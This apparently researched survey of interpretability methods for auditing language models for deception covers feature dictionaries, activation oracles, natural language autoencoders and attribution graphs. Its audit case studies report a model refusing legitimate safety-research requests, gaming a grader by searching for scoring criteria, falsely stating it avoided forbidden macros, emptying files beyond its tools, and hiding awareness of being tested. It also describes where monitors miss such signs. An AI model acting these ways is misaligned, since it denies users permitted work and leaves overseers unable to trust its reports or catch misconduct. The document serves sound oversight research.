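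Once features are labelled, an auditor can search the labels for words such as "deceive" or "conceal", or list the features that were active on a suspicious transcript. She can also find features by example. For its 2026 audits, Anthropic built pairs of texts that contrast on a chosen concept and selected the features that responded differently to the two texts. This method relies less on the labels, but it requires the same kind of examples as training a probe.

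Nothing in the pipeline is specific to deception. One run labels the whole dictionary, and it takes the same resources however many labels the auditor later reads.

### Where labels mislead

The scoring step tests whether a label fits passages like those that activated the feature, but it is worse at revealing what the feature misses. To test for this, Tian and colleagues showed a language model a feature's activating passages, asked it to write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out the label because adding automatic descriptions, which were sometimes too general, had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

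In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features examined had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the passages were fair tests, rating 79% of those that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

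Most well-labelled features therefore did well on the test, but it left out the rarest ones. Of 10,000 sampled features, only 2,061 had enough activating passages and still responded when the researchers shortened those passages. A feature for some unusual form of deceit might well be among those excluded. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider, which is a problem for an auditor who wants a large dictionary so that rare concepts get their own features.

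A feature can fail to activate on inputs that its label covers, and one known cause is absorption. When a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity rule favours activating only the more specific one, so the mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra. A general "deception" feature could likewise stay inactive on a kind of deceit that has its own feature. An auditor can investigate when a deception feature activates, but its inactivity is much weaker evidence and doesn't establish that the model is honest.

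An active feature can also mislead an auditor, because its label describes what it represents but doesn't explain why it is active or what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool gave a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, which suggested that the model was deceiving the user on purpose. A causal analysis of the computation found a more innocent explanation: the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it used that result instead of the tool's output.

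The deception features were active on the tokens after the false report, and Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had given the answer. The label fitted what the model represented but was misleading about what had caused the false report.

A feature's effect can be even harder to predict from its label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on features related to transgressive actions, meaning actions that are unsafe or against the rules. In some contexts, artificially strengthening such features made the bad action more likely. In others, it made the model more cautious or led it to refuse, apparently because the transgression had become more salient. An auditor who read "transgressive action" as a measure of bad intent would therefore sometimes mistake caution for bad intent.

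### Whether another dictionary would find the same features

A label is also unreliable if the feature it describes is unreliable. If training the autoencoder again on the same model produces different features, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model.

Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of sparse autoencoder on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. To compare two autoencoders, they paired their features one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity in direction. They then counted the features that closely matched their partners. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the 500-million-token reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

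The smaller dictionaries did nearly as well as the reference on many other measures. Even with 5 million training tokens, they reconstructed activations only slightly worse, and their labels sometimes scored higher. A team could therefore do without most of the training data and get a dictionary that does well in ordinary tests, even though most of its features have no close counterpart in the larger one.

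Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work which found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. But other researchers have found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed to reconstruct activations, and that they cluster in regions of activation space that recur from run to run. Two autoencoders might therefore divide the same region into different features. If so, the information about deception is present, but how it is divided among features is partly arbitrary.

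A mathematical result in the same paper shows that, under certain conditions, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. One condition is that a single best set of features exists. That remains an assumption for real language models, so more data alone may not settle which features are the right ones.

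The benchmarks meant to help auditors choose a good dictionary are less reliable than many researchers had assumed. Chanin examined six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them measure the effect of switching off features tied to a concept, such as a person's gender or profession. At one common setting, scores on both fell as training went on, so a user would have concluded that the less trained dictionary was better. Chanin advises against using either.

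The other evaluations were sounder but poor at distinguishing similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven only measured how well the dictionary reconstructed activations. On several other measures, a different variant scored highest for each starting point.

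A good label score is also weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones on automatic interpretability. Evidently, the passages that activate a random direction most strongly can still share a theme that a language model will label.

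Despite these findings, auditors can still use a dictionary to generate leads. If a feature leads an auditor to a transcript in which the model really is hiding something, it doesn't matter whether that feature would have had different boundaries in another dictionary. The findings weaken claims that rest on the dictionary alone much more, such as the claim that a model has no representation of a given aim.

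### What the features contributed to an audit

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is one of the better-documented cases of a developer auditing its own model with sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic trained one dictionary on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a version saved during post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text. Staff checked that the dictionary rebuilt the activations of other saved versions about as well, with a similar number of features active at a time. They then applied it to those versions instead of training a new dictionary for each. The check shows that the dictionary as a whole still worked, but it is weaker evidence that every label still fitted.

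In one investigation, Anthropic staff tried to understand why Opus 4.6 still refused some reasonable requests to help with AI safety research. On Anthropic's test, it refused 14% of such requests, down from around 60% for the previous generation of Claude models. In one example, a user asked for software that would make test prompts more realistic so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, partly on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations, which made little sense because the software was meant to improve them.

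The staff suspected that the model's stated reason might be a cover story. They found features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour active on the user's request, starting around the phrase about the model not being able to tell. Because these features were active before the model began its reply, Anthropic interprets them as the model's view of the request. The staff found no additional features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave its odd justification. They concluded that the model had honestly mistaken a legitimate request for a harmful one.

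The positive half of this finding is fairly convincing, and a model trained to describe activations in words produced a similar description. The negative half is weaker because it relies on features not activating, which Tian's results give reason to treat with caution. The request had also already activated deception features, which could have masked any related to the model's own conduct.

It also isn't clear that the staff needed the dictionary. They already had behavioural evidence for the same diagnosis, since small changes to the prompt often removed the refusal and the model seemed to react to phrasing common in attempts at misuse. A probe for harmful requests might have confirmed the diagnosis. The dictionary did let them check for several kinds of concealment without training a detector for each.

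If a model behaves well only because it believes it is being tested, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Anthropic's staff monitored sparse autoencoder features related to this belief on a fraction of the transcripts from post-training. One group of these features was active for non-spurious reasons in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In some of these transcripts, the model had to deal with an increasingly emotional conversation. In others, it was given an empty database to work with or a false theorem to prove, and wondered whether the fault was part of a test.

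At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone reading a few hundred transcripts could easily miss the problem. But the model usually also wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so a language model reading the transcripts could have found most of these cases. The features therefore helped more by saving effort than by revealing anything hidden.

The strongest case for a general dictionary comes from a method that doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance. Anthropic compared saved versions of the model and inspected the features whose activity had changed the most. For Opus 4.6 the changes were mostly reassuring. For example, features for factual accuracy became more active in honesty tests, and features for science-fiction AIs became less active in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same comparison had revealed a large increase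 in awareness of being tested. A probe could have detected that change only if somebody had thought to train one, so an auditor doing this kind of search needs the dictionary or something equally general.

### From monitoring features to reading descriptions

Two months later, Anthropic used features on a larger scale while training Mythos Preview. Staff chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and added others they had noticed in individual transcripts. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of its usual maximum.

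This threshold flags many transcripts. If 50 features behaved independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed it for at least one feature. Claude models therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

The review found some real misconduct. In one episode, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug in the training task left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model in such a case might teach it to ignore restrictions.

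The second episode also shows that an audit can be hard to separate from ordinary development. The staff were looking for misalignment and found a faulty training task, which a developer would want to fix anyway. Anthropic says it corrected some of the training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal. The dictionary could therefore still affect the model's weights indirectly, through those corrections.

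By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's published audits had moved from sparse autoencoders to natural language autoencoders. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from that text. The section on model internals in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relies on this tool and reports no sparse autoencoder features. The same section in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, does likewise.

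These two audits suggest that an auditor can assess a leading model without a labelled list of features, though Anthropic may still use dictionaries for other purposes. This weakens the argument that deception detection depends on sparse autoencoders in particular. It is weaker evidence that deception detection doesn't depend on general-purpose tools, because the replacement is about as general.

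## Models trained to describe activations in words

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with a language model that writes about activations in English. An oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether it comes from a true statement, while a natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation without being given a question.

### Questions with known answers

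Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model under study by training a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers insert one of the activations they want to ask about:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the inserted activation, and h is the vector that the oracle computes at the placeholder after its second layer. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

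To train an oracle, researchers need activations they already know something about. Karvonen and colleagues took some from conversations in which an instruction gave the model a personality, and asked the oracle questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They also used seven yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the stretch of text the activations came from, which can be done with any text. The full training set had about a million examples.

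Only the questions about true and false statements come close to lie detection. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a more recent recipe, with 37.5% of the training on modelling the user, 37.5% on predicting surrounding text, and 25% on predicting the model's replies and reasoning.

Oracles can nevertheless detect things their training never covered. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. An oracle trained only on the unmodified model named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It was still wrong about four times in five, and because the researchers had not trained it to express uncertainty, an auditor who didn't know the word would usually get no warning.

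Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests of published oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle used to predict which of two answers a model was about to give had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### From activation to text and back

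An oracle is useful only to an auditor who knows what to ask, a requirement that natural language autoencoders remove. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one. The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor uses that description to rebuild the activation.

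The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a stand-in, and the researchers replace its usual input vector with the activation h. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at h. Training minimises the average error of that guess:

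L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, and E is the average over many activations and the explanations written for them. The researchers first scale both vectors to length one, so the squared error equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the original and the guess. An explanation therefore scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation's direction from it.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

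variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing that average every time, and 1 is perfect.

Copies of the target model can't do this task without further training. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, while the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

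Both models then train together to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its discrete word choices. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation. The reward for each is −‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation and AR(z) is its reconstruction from explanation z, and training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from the explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

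Variance explained rises during training to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used about a million explanations to train a small autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with eight explanations for each of 256 activations in each of 500 rounds.

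### What the tool borrows from capability work

This objective is not specific to deception. An explanation that mentions deceit earns a higher reward only if the mention helps to reconstruct the activation. About 95% of the text in Anthropic's training mix resembles the general text that language models first learn from, and the rest comes from training transcripts of earlier Claude models.

The method also relies on abilities that developers built for other reasons. The target model supplies the starting weights for both halves, and another strong model writes the summaries for the warm start. For the open models, the reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train models in mathematics and programming.

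A more capable target model may therefore give auditors a better tool. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests of how informative the explanations were, although it explained less variance. This is weak evidence because the three autoencoders had different amounts of training. There may also be things that no copy of the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

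Training a verbaliser depends heavily on general-purpose infrastructure, but much of the benefit goes from capability work to auditing. The critics' objection is about auditing work benefiting capability work. Using an existing reinforcement learning system to train a verbaliser doesn't by itself improve that system. The finished tool could more plausibly help developers, because it describes any activation, whether or not deception is involved. For example, it helped Anthropic trace a bug that made Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in other languages.

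### Suspicions that a model doesn't state

The most distinctive use of natural language autoencoders has been to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic has also found evaluation awareness with dictionary features, but in most of those cases the model had written down its suspicion that it was being tested.

Counting only the suspicions a model states can even make its awareness of being tested appear to fall when it is rising. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

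Asking the model afterwards may lead it to connect clues that it hadn't connected while it was working, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model check whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

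In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined. In one transcript, it expressed no suspicion in its reasoning, but an explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the model showed signs of being aware that it was being tested. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The 16% result matters more for safety than the SWE-bench result, because a model that recognises a safety test has an obvious reason to be careful.

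Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. In a later system card, Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and the model did not always state it.

The same method can suggest a motive for conduct that is already visible. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and wrote in its code that it had not. Anyone reading the code could see that this claim was false. The explanations described the model as thinking about a grader and regarding the claim as a way to mislead the grader.

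### Three checks on the measurements

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether their measurements changed accordingly.

The team first compared tests with real use. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The team also included real traffic with harmful requests or attempts to bypass safeguards, because it can resemble a safety test. Flagging rates across the real traffic were low but not zero.

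Next, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. While the model worked, they added this difference to its activations or subtracted it from them. Adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six evaluations they tried, even on academic question sets where the model never mentioned a test.

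Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results fit the claim that the tool tracks the model's belief, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as any belief about it. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model and has the same information about benchmarks, so it could identify SWE-bench from traces of the text even if the target model had drawn no conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Changing the activations avoids the problem with the text,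 but the researchers made the change at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so it may only have described what they had put there.

The percentages are also relative, as the researchers stress. A figure of 26% depends on how many tokens they read, and does not mean that the model was 26% sure it was in a test. If each token's explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the researchers would flag 26% of transcripts by reading 50 tokens in each, about 6% by reading ten, and about 95% by reading 500. The figures are useful for comparing evaluations under the same procedure, but they don't give the true rate of awareness.

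The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion of being tested than the model openly stated. The model stated this suspicion in a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. More worryingly, even the explanations for tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test.

### Tests with a known answer

A low rate on ordinary conversations means that the tool rarely raises false alarms there. That rate doesn't measure how often the tool would wrongly report awareness when a conversation looks like a test but the model believes it is real. Measuring that requires a model organism whose belief is known in each case.

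Donnelly and colleagues trained a model from Qwen3.5-27B that adds the symbol § to its answer when it recognises a test, but rarely mentions the test in its reasoning. When its instructions said it was not in an evaluation, the symbol appeared in under 1% of responses on every dataset where they tried this. They then tested whether other methods could predict the symbol from the activations before it. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The best version of the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely, reached 0.717, and the best activation oracle setting reached 0.632.

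None of these is reliable enough for an audit, but the test also has limits. The symbol mostly tracks whether text looks like an exam question, and it seldom appears on safety tests unless the model is told in its instructions that it is being evaluated. The experiment also left out natural language autoencoders, so their false-alarm rate for unspoken awareness remains unknown. Still, the poor results for probes weaken the argument that a simpler tool could do the same job.

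Bazzani and Mossing reported a false-alarm rate for a different kind of concealment. Mossing also worked on the original method. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up the missing information and didn't admit it. Explanations of the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model represented the information as fake. In transcripts without invented information, about 1% of explanations gave a false alarm.

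As with dictionary features, if any one of 50 explanations can flag a transcript, even a 1% false-alarm rate per explanation can produce many false flags. An auditor would do better to require several explanations to agree.

### Invented details

Explanations often contain false claims about the text. One described a poem about a rabbit but also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication from the summer of 2026, reports that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Anthropic's staff therefore look for themes and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

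An auditor can easily catch errors about the text by checking the transcript, but she can't check claims about what the model intends that way, and those are usually the claims she cares about.

The training objective helps explain the errors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) points out that the loss never compares an explanation with a similar but false one. He tested one published autoencoder, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The right explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The second result is compatible with guessing (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 percentage points), so an explanation can identify the right activation and still get an important detail wrong.

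In the replication, researchers trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents. It explained 0.70 of the variance, close to Anthropic's 0.75. They then repeated the training with a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. This version still explained 0.68 of the variance, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

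A high score for variance explained doesn't show that the explanations are true. One likely reason is that most of the score comes from the last paragraph of each explanation, which quotes the final words of the text. Claude usually quoted those words correctly even when it made up everything else. The exact figures probably don't apply to Opus 4.6, because the experiment used a small model and the explanations for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate.

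More training doesn't necessarily help an auditor either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, though reconstruction kept improving. An additional reward for true claims made the explanations more accurate when the researchers applied it for 50 rounds at the end, but mainly made them vague when it was applied throughout training.

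### Whether the activations are needed

An explanation can be accurate but contain only what the auditor could have learned from the transcript. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that tools of this kind can succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. Success on these benchmarks may therefore show only that the tool can recover or guess the input text.

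Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that Qwen3-8B had but couldn't report. They asked it to judge an author's age or native language, or the period of a book, from either the text or explanations of its own activations. It did better with the explanations for nearly every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so for facts like these an auditor could ask a stronger model to read the document.

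A stronger reader helps less with questions about the target model itself, such as whether it suspected a test. The case for using activations to answer these questions is better in principle, but the evidence is harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

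### Running costs and cheaper versions

Anthropic's autoencoders produce about 500 tokens of explanation for every activation. Explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Training also takes a lot of compute, because it involves reinforcement learning with two language models. Probes and dictionaries need much less compute to run on every token.

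The choice of layer also affects the results. When Anthropic tried the method on a model with a planted hidden objective, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to the objective. Others trained about two-thirds of the way through the model didn't, although their output mentioned some of the resulting behaviours. Bazzani and Mossing's verbaliser took activations from 28 layers at once, which helped it recover secret words that were clearer in early layers.

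They also reduced the number of explanations by averaging activations over up to 256 tokens. At that width, 40 explanations would cover the 10,000-token transcript. Averaging made invented information easier to find as long as the window stayed within the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find because their signal was strongest at a single token. Since the best width depends on the target, an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can't know which width to choose.

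*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on an original model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in variance explained. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 models that had learned to conceal a word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. Training a new verbaliser for each model would have cost more than the audit.

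Some variants work across different models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses small trained adapters to translate other models' activations into a form that a published Qwen autoencoder can process. A classifier given only the autoencoder's descriptions recognised aspects of the models' behaviour with 84.9% to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% when the descriptions came from Qwen's own activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also saves effort by training only an adapter, not the language model, in its first stage.

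Bazzani and Mossing designed their improvements around auditing tasks and then released the code. This is a fairly clear case of induced work, whereas an auditor who reuses a published autoencoder adds little to the supply of general tools. A developer who wants to know why a model fails at some ordinary task can also use the project's multilayer input, averaging and reward for true claims.

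## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others, and how much each contributed to the output, for one prompt and one output token. It helps an auditor understand a representation's effect on the model's output, which a feature label or written description doesn't show.

### Building a graph

The standard method comes from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). In a model's MLP layers, the effect of one concept on another depends on what else is active, so researchers first replace these layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that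 layer and every later one.

The result is a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The team's largest one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The team therefore corrects the copy separately for each prompt by adding error terms, which are the differences between each MLP layer's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each position draws on the others as strongly as it did in the original run. These corrections make the copy's output on that prompt identical to the original's.

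With these parts fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to any later feature. The graph records this effect as an edge from a source s to a target t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit of that strength. The researchers compute w from gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of a network affects another. For transcoders that each cover one layer, w = dᵀJe, where d is the direction the source feature writes in, e is the direction the target feature reads, and the matrix J describes how the rest of the model carries a change from d to e. Computing the edges into one target takes a backward pass through the model.

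### An example with three features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found that the model works out "Texas" as an intermediate step. The toy version below uses invented numbers and three features, for Texas, for capital cities, and for saying "Austin". The output is the score the model gives "Austin" before it turns scores into probabilities.

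| Source | Strength | Effect per unit on "say Austin" | Edge to "say Austin" | Effect per unit on output | Edge to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Capital cities | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error terms | | | 0.2 | | 0.6 |
| Say "Austin" | 2.5 | | | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | | 7.0 |

The edges into "say Austin" add up to 2.5, which is also its strength, and it adds 5.0 to the output. Texas supplies 1.5 of the 2.5, or 60%, so 3.0 of the 5.0 points trace back to Texas. The direct edge from Texas to the output adds another 1.2, bringing its total to 4.2 of the output's 7.0 points. By the same arithmetic, 1.0 point, or 14% of the output, comes from error terms that nobody can interpret.

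A real graph is far bigger, with around a hundred active features per token and sometimes millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Because hundreds of nodes can remain, a person then groups those that play the same role, such as several features for Texas, and identifies the main paths.

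A graph describes the corrected copy, so its paths are hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by changing features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What a graph requires

Attribution graphs depend on more general-purpose components than any other method in the stack. They need a labelled dictionary, which in this case must cover every layer of the model, as well as gradients through the full network and someone who can interpret the result.

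Training the dictionary alone can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens, 32 times as many as in the largest sparse autoencoder runs by Ghosh and colleagues. Once trained, though, the same transcoder can be used to produce graphs for any number of prompts.

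The skill needed to read an attribution graph is harder to quantify. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture within one or two hours, though follow-up experiments take longer. Even experts mislabel features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They caught the mistake by checking the feature against every two-digit addition problem, but nobody can check a feature about deceit against every possible case.

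Open-source tools have spared other teams much of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for making graphs of popular open-weight models, with a browser interface hosted by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. The library computes the edges, displays the graph and lets users test it by changing features, but it needs pre-trained transcoders. Neuronpedia also hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations. A more recent library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), covers cross-layer transcoders as well as graphs. Its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Schmidt Sciences programme called SAFE-AI, so safety funding is paying for at least some of the general-purpose tooling.

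The open tools work best on short texts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct, ran *circuit-tracer* on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one GPU. It kept at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) set a similar limit of 7,500 nodes, partly to save memory. An agent's transcript can run to thousands of words, so an auditor using these tools would first have to know which passage to examine.

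### The answer the model had already worked out

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff already knew which reply they wanted to explain. They had rigged a tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's instructions told it to report results accurately but presented the tool's output as hidden from the user. The user therefore had no way to notice a false report.

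The transcript fits at least two explanations. The model might have read 492, decided to conceal it and given another number, as the active deception features seemed to suggest. Or it might have worked out 491 itself and repeated that number without properly using the tool's result. Text descriptions of the activations had pointed to the second explanation, and the staff computed an attribution graph to test it.

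The graph contained two paths to the answer. One started at the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active and pushed the model towards 492. The other started in the user's question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model had called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both places, but more strongly to its earlier calculation, so it answered 491.

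This is good evidence that the wrong report came from a precomputed answer rather than a plan to deceive. A detector that could only output "deceptive" could not have distinguished the two explanations, because that output would have been consistent with both. Two other tests supported the earlier finding that the model recognised its answer as false once it had written it. On the token after 491, Anthropic's activation oracle generated the description that the assistant was "about to complete a deceptive response". When the staff had Opus 4.6 continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

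A detector that scores each token separately would have done better, since it could show that the signs of deception appeared only after the false report. But a low score before the report might also mean that the detector had missed something. The graph added positive evidence for a different cause, which is more convincing than a low score.

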